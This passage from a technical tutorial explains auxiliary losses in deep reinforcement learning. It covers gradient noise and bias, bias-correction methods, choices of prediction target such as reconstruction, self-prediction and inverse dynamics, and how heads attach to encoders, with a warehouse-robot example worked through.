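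Nobody knows b in advance, either. The obvious estimate is the difference between the two gradients, but with independent errors its variance is σ_v² + σ_a², so, as Oberst and colleagues point out, the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the original quantity. They also note that, for a single quantity, no way of combining the two estimates beats the unbiased one at every possible bias. Kladny and colleagues estimated the effects of 30 treatments from 300 experimental and 600 observational records. Under strong, widespread bias, the experimental records alone gave an error of 2.79. The ideal weights would have reduced it to 0.10, but weights calculated from the estimated bias reduced it only to 2.77. Assuming beforehand that the bias was small reduced it to 0.76.

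The best weight also changes during training. *Linear Speedup in Personalized Collaborative Learning* (Chayti, Karimireddy et al., 2021) studies a learner that averages its own gradients with those of helpers whose objectives differ from its own. Over many steps the noise averages out, but the bias keeps pushing in the same direction. Unless the helpers share the learner's optimum, their best weight therefore shrinks to zero as training gets longer. This supports lowering λ late in training if the head was added to reduce noise.

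This analysis does not count the benefit of better features. A distance gradient orthogonal to the value gradient is useless as an estimate of it, but it may build a feature that the value head depends on later in training.

### Why immediate targets are often less noisy

In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) give the clearest argument that an auxiliary loss's gradient is itself less noisy. One of their auxiliary heads for Atari agents predicted whether the immediate reward was positive, negative or zero. This is almost the same task as learning a value function with γ = 0, but they argue that the head's gradient is less noisy because neither the randomness of the policy nor bootstrapping error affects it.

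To illustrate the first part of the argument, suppose the warehouse robot clips the pallet on its next step one time in four, and the network's estimate for the next state is 0.70 after a clean step and 0.45 after a collision. The bootstrapped target for the current image is then 0.63 three times out of four and 0.405 otherwise, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The range sensor reading for that image is 1.5 metres in either case.

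Bootstrapping error can bias the targets without scattering them. If the frozen network's estimates are all 0.1 too low, every target is too low by the same amount. The problem arises between updates, when the targets change with the network. Agents can slow this change by computing the targets with an older copy of the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, includes this option in its target formula. A distance label doesn't need an older copy because it doesn't change with the network. This makes it more stable over time, but measuring gradient variance at one moment won't show this advantage.

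A supervised label can also be as random as a return. Whether the robot will collide within the next 20 steps depends on its later actions and on the forklifts, so a head that predicts this has noisy targets even if every label is correct. (Faulty labels add errors of their own.)

The results of Shelhamer and colleagues suggest that auxiliary losses do more than reduce gradient noise. In one set of experiments, they trained the encoder on auxiliary tasks, discarded the heads, and then began reinforcement learning. Pretraining on several tasks together made the agents 1.3 times as data-efficient on average across six games, and 2.7 times over the first 10 million iterations. Because the auxiliary losses were absent during reinforcement learning, they could not have reduced gradient noise by adding a less noisy gradient, so the gain must have come from the encoder's initial weights. Reward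 prediction, the task explicitly justified by the noise argument, was not consistently the best choice.

### Subtracting the bias

If bias limits what an auxiliary gradient can do, an engineer can try to measure the bias and subtract it. Chayti and Karimireddy (2022), in *Optimization with Access to Auxiliary Information*, work out when this succeeds. They want to minimise a target function f whose gradients are expensive or scarce, with the help of a function h whose gradients are cheap. At the start of each cycle they store the current weights x as a snapshot and compute both gradients there. They then take several steps with the helper's gradient plus a correction. At the new weights y, the corrected gradient is

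$$\nabla h(y) - \nabla h(x) + \nabla f(x)$$

At the snapshot itself, the two helper terms cancel and the corrected gradient is exactly that of f. Further away, it is accurate if the gradients of f and h change in similar ways as the weights move. The similarity condition says this in terms of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

$$\|\nabla^2 f(x) - \nabla^2 h(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } x$$

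The error of the corrected gradient is then at most δ times the distance from y to x. The condition allows the two gradients to be very different, since any constant difference between them cancels.

Their toy example makes the failure without correction easy to follow. The target is f(x) = ½x², with its minimum at 0, and the helper is

$$h(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\delta)\left(x - \frac{\zeta}{1+\delta}\right)^2$$

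where ζ sets the bias. Take δ = 0 and ζ = 10, so the helper's minimum is at 10, and let every step cover half the distance to the minimum of whichever function is in use. A naive method alternates one step on f with nine steps on h. It ends up cycling between about 5 and 10 and never gets near 0. With the correction, the gradient at y is (y − 10) − (x − 10) + x = y, which is exactly the gradient of f. Starting from 8, ten corrected steps bring the weight to 0.008. The example contains no noise at all, so a larger batch or a quieter helper would not save the naive method.

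When the gradients are noisy, the correction is noisy too, and Chayti and Karimireddy smooth it with a running average over cycles. Here correlation helps, because the correction subtracts one gradient from the other:

$$\sigma_{f-h}^2 = \sigma_f^2 + \sigma_h^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(g_f, g_h)$$

If the target and helper gradients are independent, with variances of 9 and 1, their difference has a variance of 10, which is more than that of the target gradient alone. With a covariance of 1, the variance of the difference falls to 8. The paper's bound on how many target gradients the method needs has a leading term proportional to δσ_{f−h}², compared with Lσ_f² for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, where L limits how fast the gradient of f can change. The method can therefore gain from similar curvature, which makes δ smaller, from correlated noise, which makes σ_{f−h}² smaller, or from both. The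 paper leaves open how to obtain helper gradients with the right correlation. An obvious approach is to compute both losses on the same batch, but this does not guarantee a positive covariance.

The method worked well in their tests on image classification, where rotating the helper's images by larger angles hurt the naive method but hardly affected the corrected one. They did not test reinforcement learning, and they say that their similarity condition will not hold in general. A value loss adds another difficulty because its targets change, which makes a stored correction go out of date. A perfect correction also removes the auxiliary task's own effect on the encoder, so on average only the value loss shapes the features. This would defeat the purpose of adding the distance head to make the encoder represent obstacles. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) uses a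 simpler safeguard, applying the auxiliary gradient only when following it would also lower the main loss.

### Measuring the noise in a real run

Raw gradient variances are not comparable between losses because they depend on units. Recording distances in centimetres instead of metres, and scaling the head's weights to match, multiplies the auxiliary gradient at the encoder by 10,000 and its variance by 100 million, though the head makes the same predictions. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) uses a ratio without units, called the simplified noise scale. This is the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all weights, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. It equals the batch size at which noise and signal are equally large.

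They get both quantities from gradients at two batch sizes. A batch of B examples has an expected squared gradient length of |G|² + S/B, where S is the summed variance for one example. Two batch sizes give two equations, with the solution

$$|G|^2 = \frac{B_2|G_{B_2}|^2 - B_1|G_{B_1}|^2}{B_2 - B_1}, \qquad S = \frac{|G_{B_1}|^2 - |G_{B_2}|^2}{1/B_1 - 1/B_2}$$

For the warehouse robot, invented but typical-looking measurements might be:

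| Loss | Squared length, batch of 32 | Squared length, batch of 256 | Signal, \|G\|² | Variance, S | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 64 | 1,600 |
| Distance | 1.125 | 0.578 | 0.5 | 20 | 40 |

To compare the losses fairly, the engineer should freeze the encoder, the heads and any older copy of the network that computes targets, then draw many batches and backpropagate the two losses separately. They should record only the gradient that reaches the encoder, before the optimiser rescales or clips it. McCandlish and colleagues average the estimates of |G|² and S separately before dividing, because a ratio of two noisy numbers is biased. The formulas assume independent examples, but neighbouring frames from one run are correlated, so each batch should mix frames from many runs. The measurement is worth repeating early, midway and late in training.

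*Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) gives a good model for the procedure. It compares two estimators of the same gradient, using 64 paired draws at a fixed encoder state and including every trainable encoder weight. Across nine such tests, one estimator had 291 to 590 times less variance than the other and took 11–14% more computing time per draw. An auxiliary loss, however, changes the gradient being estimated, so a low noise scale for the distance head is not enough. The engineer also needs the direction of the average value gradient, estimated from a separate set of batches. Projecting g_v and g_v + λg_a onto that direction gives the signal without and with the head, which the engineer can compare with the variance of each gradient.

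Published measurements of gradient noise from a value loss and an auxiliary loss at the same encoder are hard to find, and the nearest figures come from separate networks. McCandlish and colleagues found average noise scales of 1,000 to 20,000 frames for agents on Atari games and about 24 million for the team version of the video game Dota 2. For a network that reconstructs photographs of house numbers, the figure was 2, which fits the idea that predicting images gives a low-noise gradient. But a classifier trained on the same photographs averaged 4,000, well within the Atari range, so supervised labels alone do not make a gradient less noisy. Noise scales also tend to grow during training, because the signal shrinks as the loss falls. A distance head that has nearly finished learning may therefore add mostly noise.

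Other papers measure either gradient noise or the effect of an auxiliary loss, but not both. *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divided the average gradient of each weight by its standard deviation within a batch, for DQN and Soft Actor-Critic. The mean ratio was sometimes as low as 0.01 from early in training. At that level, it would take about 10,000 independent examples for the signal to equal the noise, so there is plenty of noise to remove. To learn why auxiliary losses help, *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) compared Soft Actor-Critic with and without one. The agent with the auxiliary loss earned nearly 300 reward after 500,000 steps, while the other was still near zero after a million. The researchers plotted the shape of the critic's loss around the trained weights, which doesn't measure how much gradients vary between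 batches, and concluded that the auxiliary loss might make optimisation easier.

An auxiliary head might also reduce noise indirectly, by improving the value estimates that actor-critic agents use to judge each action. Better estimates can give the policy a less noisy gradient, even if the auxiliary gradient is noisy or points in a different direction from the value gradient. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) compared judging each turn with perfect value estimates to judging whole runs by their outcome. Judging each turn gave a signal-to-noise ratio 17 times higher when only one state in 51 required a real decision, and 2.3 times higher when every state did. The experiment did not include auxiliary heads, and no head will make value estimates perfect.

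## Choosing what the head predicts

The choice of target matters because it determines which differences between images the encoder has to keep. The head can predict different targets for two images only if their features differ, but the encoder can merge images that share a target without making the head less accurate. Predicting the colour of the floor therefore won't help the warehouse robot notice a pallet, though it may give an even less noisy gradient than predicting the distance to the nearest obstacle.

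### One value function is not enough

Most theory on this question assumes a linear value head, whose estimate is a weighted sum of the features. With one row of features per state in a matrix Φ and the head's weights in w, the estimates for all states are

$$V = \Phi w$$

The head can be exactly right only if the true value function lies in the span of the features, meaning that some choice of weights gives the correct value in every state. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) points out that this condition is not enough for efficient learning, because the agent's estimates keep changing and the features have to fit the intermediate estimates too.

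Suppose the robot is four steps from the station and always takes a detour that adds three steps, whether or not a pallet blocks the aisle. Both situations then have a value of 0.531, and a single feature equal to 1 in both satisfies the span condition. If the robot then learns to drive straight on when the aisle is clear, the values become 0.729 (clear) and 0.531 (blocked), but the feature still allows only one number for both. The best compromise is 0.63, which is off by 0.099 in each situation. A feature that represents the old policy's values exactly may therefore be unable to represent the values of an improved policy.

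Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value-Improvement Path*, describe this as overfitting to the current value function. Their value-improvement path is the sequence of value functions that an agent passes through as its policy improves, ending at the optimal one, Q*. If the features can fit every function on the agent's path with an error of at most ε, the long-run gap between the agent's policy and the best one obeys

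$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\|Q^* - Q^{\pi_k}\| \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At γ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 180ε, so an error of 0.01 allows a gap of 1.8, which is more than a delivery is worth. The bound is a reason to reduce ε, but it is too loose to give a useful estimate of performance.

Future policies aren't available during training, so Dabney and colleagues added heads that predict the values of the agent's recent past policies, assuming that value functions change with some regularity over training. They trained agents on 57 Atari games, saved each network every 2 million frames, and tested how well its features could fit the value functions from up to 15 checkpoints earlier or later. Agents whose features better fit later value functions generally scored higher, and the agents with past-policy heads scored highest. Agents with heads that learned values for random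 pseudo-rewards did worse overall, but they did best in some games where exploration is especially hard.

### How random heads shape features when rewards are rare

Those exceptions fit Lyle and Rowland's analysis, which starts from an agent that has not yet found any reward. In a linear model, the value loss changes the features in proportion to the value error multiplied by the head's weights. In the toy network with one weight per part, an error of 0.13 and a head weight of w = 1 moved the encoder weight by 0.013. Before the first delivery, the network can fit its near-zero targets by shrinking w. If w falls to 0.01, the same error moves the encoder weight by only 0.00013. Even the first delivery, with an error of 1, would move it by only 0.001, so the features would barely change when the agent first finds reward.

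Extra heads with random weights prevent this, because their weights don't all shrink to zero. Lyle and Rowland first consider many heads that all predict the ordinary value function, each with its own random weights. With zero reward, the features then change according to

$$\frac{d\Phi_t}{dt} = -(I-\gamma P)\,\Phi_t, \qquad \Phi_t = e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}\,\Phi_0$$

where P holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the current policy. The result depends on strong assumptions. The policy is fixed, the heads' weights stay frozen at their random starting values, and the number of heads tends to infinity. Each state has its own freely adjustable row of features, with no encoder to link similar images, and every update uses exact averages over all states. Time t is training time, scaled by the learning rate, and has nothing to do with the robot's steps.

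Two states are enough to work through the formula. The aisle ahead is either clear or blocked, and either condition lasts to the next step with probability 0.9:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9$$

Any feature over these states is a mixture of a shared component, (1, 1), and a separating component, (1, −1). Multiplying by P leaves the shared component unchanged and scales the separating component by 0.8. Under the formula, the shared component decays at a rate of 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 and the separating component at 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28.

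| Component | Factor under P | Decay rate | Left after 10 time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, (1, 1) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Separating, (1, −1) | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

A feature that starts at 2 for a clear aisle and 0 for a blocked one contains equal amounts of both components. After ten time units, its values are 0.43 and 0.31. Their average has fallen from 1 to 0.37, but the difference between them has shrunk much faster, from 2 to 0.12.

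In larger environments, every pattern over the states fades in the same way. The patterns that the dynamics change slowly are the last to fade, so the features increasingly line up with them. These are the eigenvectors of P with the largest eigenvalues. This is often useful, because slow patterns, such as which part of the warehouse the robot is in, matter for many possible rewards. It is less useful for hazards that come and go. If the forklift's status (present or absent) lasts to the next step with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the separating component decays at a rate of 0.82, and only 0.0003 of it remains after ten time units. A generic target can therefore remove the distinction that keeps the robot safe, which is a reason to consider a head that predicts danger directly.

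Giving each head its own random reward stops the features from vanishing. Lyle and Rowland show that the features then settle at

$$\Phi_\infty = (I-\gamma P)^{-1}Z$$

where Z is random noise. If the random rewards are independent across states, the shared component ends up with a typical size of 1/0.1 = 10 and the separating component with 1/0.28 ≈ 3.6, or about 1.2 for the forklift. Slow patterns still dominate, but the fast ones survive. Adding heads with different discount factors has a less obvious effect. In the same limit, they shape the features as if all of them used the average discount factor, unless their starting weights occupy separate subspaces.

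Experiments support only part of this theory. On Atari, heads with random rewards did well in games with rare rewards, notably Montezuma's Revenge. To the researchers' surprise, they also helped in games with frequent rewards, but they were unstable in Seaquest. When Lyle and Rowland trained the heads' weights in a small simulated four-room building, a feature first came to resemble a slowly changing pattern but later settled on one of the fastest-changing ones. The formula may therefore describe early training better than late training.

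### Predicting rewards

The most direct alternative to predicting random rewards is to predict the real reward. Echchahed and Castro consider immediate-reward prediction especially useful when rewards are not sparse, and add that it works better when combined with a dynamics model. But hitting a pallet doesn't change the warehouse robot's immediate reward, so a reward head can be perfectly accurate even if the encoder discards all information about pallets.

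Predicting rewards a few steps ahead helps a little. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes a head that predicts the discounted sum of the next n rewards, without the bootstrapped estimate of the rewards after those. With n = 4, the target for a robot four steps from the station is 0.729 on a clean run and 0 if a collision delays the robot. The target depends on the pallet only near the station, because further away it is 0 whether or not the robot collides.

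### Predicting observations or features

A head can also learn without any reward by predicting either the next image (observation reconstruction) or only the encoder's features for it (latent self-prediction). Earlier theory suggested that reconstruction should give better features, but in practice self-prediction had often been the better auxiliary task. *When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mismatch to the theory having studied each loss alone, without a value loss.

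The two aisle states show how the value loss changes the comparison. Suppose the encoder has room for just one feature, and the value loss has produced the separating one, (1, −1). Its expected next value is always 0.8 times its current value, so a predictor that multiplies by 0.8 has no average error. The constant feature (1, 1) is just as predictable, with a factor of 1, so the self-prediction loss is no higher for the useful feature than for the useless one. The reconstruction loss, however, is lower for the constant feature. If each state is its own input and the head predicts the average next input, the best possible squared error, summed over the two states, is 1 with the separating feature and 0.64 with the constant one. Switching to the constant feature would therefore reduce the reconstruction loss, but the encoder would no longer distinguish clear from blocked.

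Voelcker and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks and a fixed policy. If the reward is a combination of no more eigenvectors of P than the encoder has features, the value loss and the self-prediction loss share a stationary solution with no value error. They do not prove that gradient descent will find this solution or stay at it. Reconstruction keeps the top singular vectors of P, so combining it with the value loss can rule out the best value estimates when the directions that matter for the reward lie outside those vectors.

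Without a value loss, the comparison reverses. Self-prediction tends towards the top eigenvectors of P and reconstruction towards its top singular vectors. These are the same when P is symmetric, as in the two-state example, but usually differ. The singular vectors are the safer choice when the reward is unknown. *R2R2* (2026) adds that the top eigenvectors always include the constant one, and argues that features should preserve it to capture the dynamics as a whole. But preserving it uses up one feature, so a representation with only one feature could contain nothing else.

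Neural networks behaved roughly as predicted on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. With 30 seeds per setting, self-prediction was the stronger auxiliary task in three of the five. When the value loss could not change the encoder, reconstruction was clearly better, and self-prediction failed to learn any relevant features in several games. Seaquest, which has the rarest rewards of the five, was an exception, because reconstruction did much better there alone than as an auxiliary task.

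Results were less clear when distractions were added to the image. With random pixels, self-prediction had a small advantage in some games. With two copies of another game running independently, no method was clearly ahead, and learning stopped completely in several cases. Warehouse camera images contain plenty of this kind of structured distraction, such as people walking past and flashing lights. Reconstruction also has a problem with small objects. A pallet that covers 7 × 7 pixels of an 84 × 84 image is only 0.7% of the image, so a decoder can leave it out with little increase in reconstruction error.

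Self-prediction alone can also collapse to identical features, which Fang and Stachenfeld guarded against with their second loss term. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) compares prediction alone with prediction plus a penalty that keeps the features orthogonal, so they do not duplicate one another. The penalty raised the score from 49.0 to 88.6 in one setting and from 54.6 to 75.5 in another. In a third, the rise from 97.5 to 101.3 was well within the spread between runs. An engineer who tries self-prediction should therefore guard against collapse from the start.

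The benefit of self-prediction depends on the task. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found it crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The paper suggests that the extra loss preserves information while the reward signal is uninformative, but interferes with learning when the reward is already a sufficient guide. Liu and colleagues found that applying self-prediction directly to the shared features did not necessarily improve performance, and suspect that it constrains the features too much. They combine it with reconstruction, so that the features have to be predictable several steps ahead and also represent what is in the camera image.

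### Predicting the action

An inverse dynamics head receives the features of two successive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. *EnvRL* (2026) uses this objective together with next-state prediction for language agents. The labels for both objectives come from the agent's own experience, so no separate labelling is needed.

Training the robot on inverse dynamics would preserve information about whatever its own movements change, such as the angle of the shelves in the camera image. The task doesn't require information about the swinging shadow of a lamp, which is an advantage over reconstruction. But the robot could also lose information about the forklift, which crosses the aisle whatever the robot does, so its position rarely helps to identify the robot's action. There is little evidence for inverse dynamics on its own. Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) obtained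 strong results on Atari with little data, but they combined it with next-state prediction and goal-reaching tasks, so their results don't show how much inverse dynamics contributed.

### Random questions about the future

An engineer who does not know which predictions will be useful can generate many at random. In *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021) build questions of the form "what will this random feature of the image be after this sequence of actions?" Their simplest experiment shows how an encoder merges states that have identical targets. An agent moves around a 7 × 7 grid surrounded by walls, and the only signal is whether it has just bumped into one. The encoder learns only from these predictions, and a separate head then learns the values of a random policy.

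If the heads predict whether one move in each of the four directions causes a bump, training pushes the encoder to separate only nine groups of cells: the four corners, the four edges and the centre. The 25 centre cells all have the same four targets, so a value head can hardly distinguish them even though their true values differ. Predicting the results of longer sequences of moves splits the groups further, and with sequences of three moves the value error fell to zero. Three moves to the left show how far away the left wall is, if the agent can reach it. Three moves to the right do the same for the right wall. Only the middle column produces no bump in either direction, so it can be identified too.

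Predicting the discounted number of future bumps under the random policy did much worse. The grid is symmetric, so mirror-image cells have the same expected number of bumps, but the reward is in the top row only. A head that predicts the number of future collisions could similarly learn the same features for a blocked aisle on the left and one on the right, so the robot's features would encode the amount of danger but not its location.

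The results also held in Atari. When the encoder learned only from the auxiliary heads, one-step predictions did worst in all six games tested, and conditioning on actions consistently helped. Across 49 games, agents whose encoders received no gradient from the main task outperformed a standard agent whose encoder did. This is strong evidence that training on random prediction targets can produce useful features, but it doesn't guarantee any particular feature, since a random feature of the image may barely depend on a pallet.

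### Other value functions and other policies

Long-run predictions need a policy as well as a signal, because how often the robot will meet a pallet depends on how it drives. *Proto-Value Networks* (Farebrother, Greaves et al., 2023) uses the simplest choice, a policy that picks actions at random. Each head predicts the discounted total of a pseudo-reward that is 1 when the agent is in some random set of states and 0 otherwise. In the two-state example, if the set contains only the blocked aisle, the head's target is about 3.2 when the aisle is clear and 6.8 when it is blocked. To predict both values accurately, the head needs an encoder that distinguishes the two states.

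In practice the sets come from random neural networks, which tend to put similar images in the same set. Sets from hash functions, which may treat two nearly identical images differently, gave much worse features. The researchers trained encoders on recorded Atari games without using the rewards, froze them, and then trained a linear value head. After 3.75 million steps of play, the resulting agents were competitive with DQN agents that had played for 50 million in many games, though the encoders had also learned from a large amount of recorded play.

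The best number of heads was larger for the wider encoder. An encoder twice the standard width did best with 10 tasks, and one eight times the standard width did best with 50 to 100. The infinite number of heads in the theory is therefore a poor guide to how many a real network should have.

Replacing the random policy with the best policy for each pseudo-reward made the features worse. *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning* (Rafiee, Jin and colleagues, 2022) found nearly the opposite. It trained encoders on four small control and grid tasks and compared heads that predict under a random policy, a policy that tends to repeat its last action, the main task's policy, and a greedy policy that maximises the head's own signal. When the signal was the change in the observation, greedy policies helped most in almost every case. Random policies often helped too. The main task's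 policy, perhaps the most natural choice, tended to be among the less useful and was sometimes worse than no pretraining.

The two studies differ in where their data came from. Farebrother and colleagues used a fixed set of recordings, so learning a greedy policy meant estimating the results of actions that the recordings might rarely contain. Rafiee and colleagues had the agent follow the auxiliary policies during pretraining. A greedy policy that seeks out change also visits more varied states, so the benefit may have come from the data rather than the prediction target. The random policy is the better supported choice for a robot that has only recorded runs, but a greedy one is worth trying if the robot can practise safely in a simulator.

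### Predicting what decides success

The targets so far have been generic, but if the engineer can say what counts as success, the head can predict the quantities in that definition. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, tested this on simulated robot arms. In their stacking task, a trial succeeds when the cube is within 4 cm of its goal position and the hand within 2 cm. When a linear model estimated the hand's position from the original network's features, it was typically off by 3.2 cm. A network whose features are less precise than the success criterion can't reliably separate success from failure. Adding a head that predicts the hand's position reduced the error to 0.14 cm.

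Better precision did not simply mean more success. The researchers ran 2,000 matched trials with and without the auxiliary head, and separated trials where only the hand had to move from trials where the arm also had to carry the cube. The table shows the percentage-point change in success rate from an overall rate of 30.1% without the head.

| What the head predicts | All trials | Only the hand must move | Arm must carry the cube |
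|---|---|---|---|
| Hand position | −1.3 | +5.9 | −8.2 |
| Cube position | −0.4 | −7.9 | +6.8 |
| Both | +5.1 | +9.1 | +1.2 |

Predicting only one of the two quantities helped the trials that tested it and hurt the others, but the overall average showed neither effect. Predicting both avoided the harm. On the three other manipulation tasks, predicting everything in the criterion raised success by about 3.5 points on two and made no significant difference on the third. Predicting quantities outside the criterion made no significant difference. The warehouse robot's criterion might be that the parcel reaches the station and the robot hits nothing on the way. A head that predicts only the parcel's position would leave out collisions, and the stacking results suggest that this could make the robot worse at avoiding them.

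That warning needs some caution because Hara and Suzuki trained one network per condition, and five stacking networks that predicted both quantities, with different seeds and weights, improved by between 1.35 and 11.35 points. Their robots also had no value function. They planned by comparing predicted features with the features of a goal image, using the distance between them, so every feature affected the choice of action. A value head can give an irrelevant feature a weight of zero, which may make partial supervision less harmful.

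Evidence from an actor-critic agent supports the same conclusion, though. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents in small grid worlds with very rare rewards. An auxiliary head described the agent's situation in a few fixed sentences, covering its position, goal, current subgoal, last action and inventory. On a task that plain PPO could not learn, predicting only the goal and subgoal also failed, with a mean return of about 0.1. Predicting the position and last action was enough to do well, while removing only the position from the full description badly hurt performance. The network could not act on a goal without features for where it was, and because the agents could see only the 5 × 5 cells in front of them, predicting their position required them to remember where they had been.

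This approach needs labels that can be hard to obtain. A simulator can supply positions and inventories exactly, but no real warehouse has a sensor for every quantity that matters. The target must also be recoverable from the agent's observations. Hara and Suzuki's joint-angle labels for one robot arm could differ by a full turn for the same pose, so no image could determine them, and predicting them did not help.

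| Target | What it makes the features keep | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | Differences in the next reward | Suited to frequent rewards (Echchahed and Castro) | Ignores collisions that cost no immediate reward |
| Next observation | Whatever fills most of the image | Better than self-prediction without a value loss (Voelcker and colleagues) | Backgrounds crowd out small hazards |
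| Next features (latent self-prediction) | Patterns that predict themselves | Stronger than reconstruction beside a value loss in three of five games (Voelcker and colleagues) | Collapse, and a drift towards slow patterns |
| Action taken (inverse dynamics) | Changes that the agent causes | Used alongside other objectives (*EnvRL*) | Ignores hazards that move on their own |
| Random predictions | Differences in many random outcomes | Good Atari features without the main loss (Zheng and colleagues) | Merges states with the same answers |
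| Other value functions | Differences in the long-run future | Past policies on 57 Atari games (Dabney and colleagues) | Depends on the policy, and slow patterns dominate |
| Chosen task quantities | The quantities on the engineer's list | Gains on four manipulation tasks (Hara and Suzuki) | Needs labels, and an incomplete list can do harm |

### An order for making the choice

For a new task, an engineer can work through the options in this order:

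1. Write down what counts as success, including events that the reward barely registers, and list the quantities that decide it. For the robot, these are its own position, the parcel's position and the distance and direction of the nearest hazard.
2. Collect pairs of observations that look similar but call for different actions, such as a clear aisle and one with a pallet at the far end. Include hazards that last only a step or two, since generic targets tend to lose those first.
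3. Check that the agent can work out each quantity from its observations, with the help of memory if necessary. Drop or redefine any that it can't.
4. If labels exist, predict all the remaining quantities on the list, not just the easiest one to measure.
5. If labels are missing, choose a generic target according to the reward. With frequent rewards, start with short-term rewards or the values of past policies. With rare rewards, start with random rewards or random predictions that extend several actions ahead. Latent self-prediction is a reasonable addition when the value loss also trains the encoder, and reconstruction or proto-value heads are better when it does not.
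6. For any target that depends on a policy, use a random policy with recorded data, and consider a greedy one only if the agent can collect its own.
7. Compute the candidate target for every pair from step 2. If the two targets in a pair are nearly equal, that head gives the encoder no reason to keep the distinction, so add a target that differs or choose another.
8. Begin with a small number of heads, around ten for random tasks on a modest network, and add more only if the encoder is large enough to benefit.

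## Connecting the head to the encoder and weighting its loss

Even with a well-chosen target, an auxiliary head can harm an agent if its gradient reaches the wrong layers or overwhelms the value gradient. The engineer must therefore decide which losses can change the encoder and how large the auxiliary loss weight λ should be.

### Which losses change the encoder

In the toy network from the first section, the value error was 0.13, the distance error was 0.5 and λ was 0.1. The same two errors move the encoder weight by different amounts, depending on the wiring:

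| Wiring | Change in encoder weight θ | New value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | +0.023 | 0.526 |
| Distance head only reads the features | +0.013 | 0.516 |
| Only the distance loss trains the encoder | +0.010 | 0.513 |

An auxiliary head is usually trained jointly with the rest of the network. Its gradient changes only the layers between the input and the point where the head attaches, so the attachment point determines how much of the network the head can shape. In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2023) trained agents whose policy and value branches shared one recurrent layer and then had two layers each. They attached their auxiliary heads to the policy branch, and moving the heads to the value branch made no significant difference to performance.

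In the second row, a stop-gradient separates the encoder from the distance head, so the head doesn't affect the value estimate or the agent's learning. This suits an engineer who has an encoder that already works well and wants a distance reading from it, perhaps to trigger an emergency stop. If the readings are poor, the encoder may have discarded information about the obstacle, and the head can't recover it because its loss doesn't train the encoder.

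The third row puts the stop-gradient under the value head instead. An agent called MR.Q works this way. As Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolation*, describe it, the encoder learns from three predictions:

$$L_{\text{enc}} = \lambda_1 L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{dynamics}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{termination}}$$

MR.Q trains its encoder to predict the reward, what happens next, and whether the episode ends. It updates the encoder periodically, separately from the value and policy networks, so the features those networks learn from stay fixed between updates. Because the value loss doesn't train the encoder, changing value targets can't disturb the features, but the value loss also can't make the encoder represent an object, such as a pallet, that all three predictions ignore.

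Zhao and colleagues added this kind of encoder to Soft Actor-Critic and tested it on 18 simulated control tasks with eight seeds each. The encoder by itself made the agent worse, particularly at locomotion, but combining it with a network design that uses normalisation and shortcut connections worked better than either change alone. Passing the raw state and action to the policy and value networks alongside the learned features raised performance by a further 25% on locomotion and 12% on manipulation. The learned features had apparently lost useful information, or changed too often for the other networks to rely on them alone. Passing in the raw state is simple when it is a short list of measurements, but a camera image would need its own encoder.

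Zheng and colleagues' Atari agents did well without any main-task gradient in the encoder, so this setup can work from pixels, but it makes the choice of auxiliary targets matter more.

### Separate encoders for policy and value

An agent with a policy and a value function can also have a separate encoder for each, because the value network sometimes has to distinguish images that the policy can treat as the same. For example, with a clear aisle ahead, the warehouse robot should drive forward whether it is four or eight steps from the station, but the values of those states are 0.729 and 0.478.

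Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far two encoders specialise. They trained PPO and two related methods on Procgen, a set of 16 games in which agents practise on some levels and face unseen ones in the test. They then estimated the mutual information between the features and several other quantities, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For PPO, separating the encoders changed it as follows, compared with a shared encoder:

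| What the features reveal | Policy encoder | Value encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return from the current state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The first row matters for generalisation, because a policy that recognises individual levels can memorise them. Separate encoders raised PPO's scores on both training and unseen levels. A separated network also beat a shared one with four times as many parameters, so extra size doesn't explain the gain. But on Atari, Moalla and colleagues found that sharing could help when rewards were frequent.

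Garcin and colleagues attribute the 37% rise in the policy encoder, which no value loss trains, to the data the agent collects. PPO uses the value estimates to judge which actions did better than expected, so the value network influences where the agent goes. This leads the agent to observations that contain more information about value, and the policy encoder extracted about the same fraction of that information as before. An auxiliary loss on the value encoder can therefore change the robot's behaviour even though the policy never uses that encoder's features.

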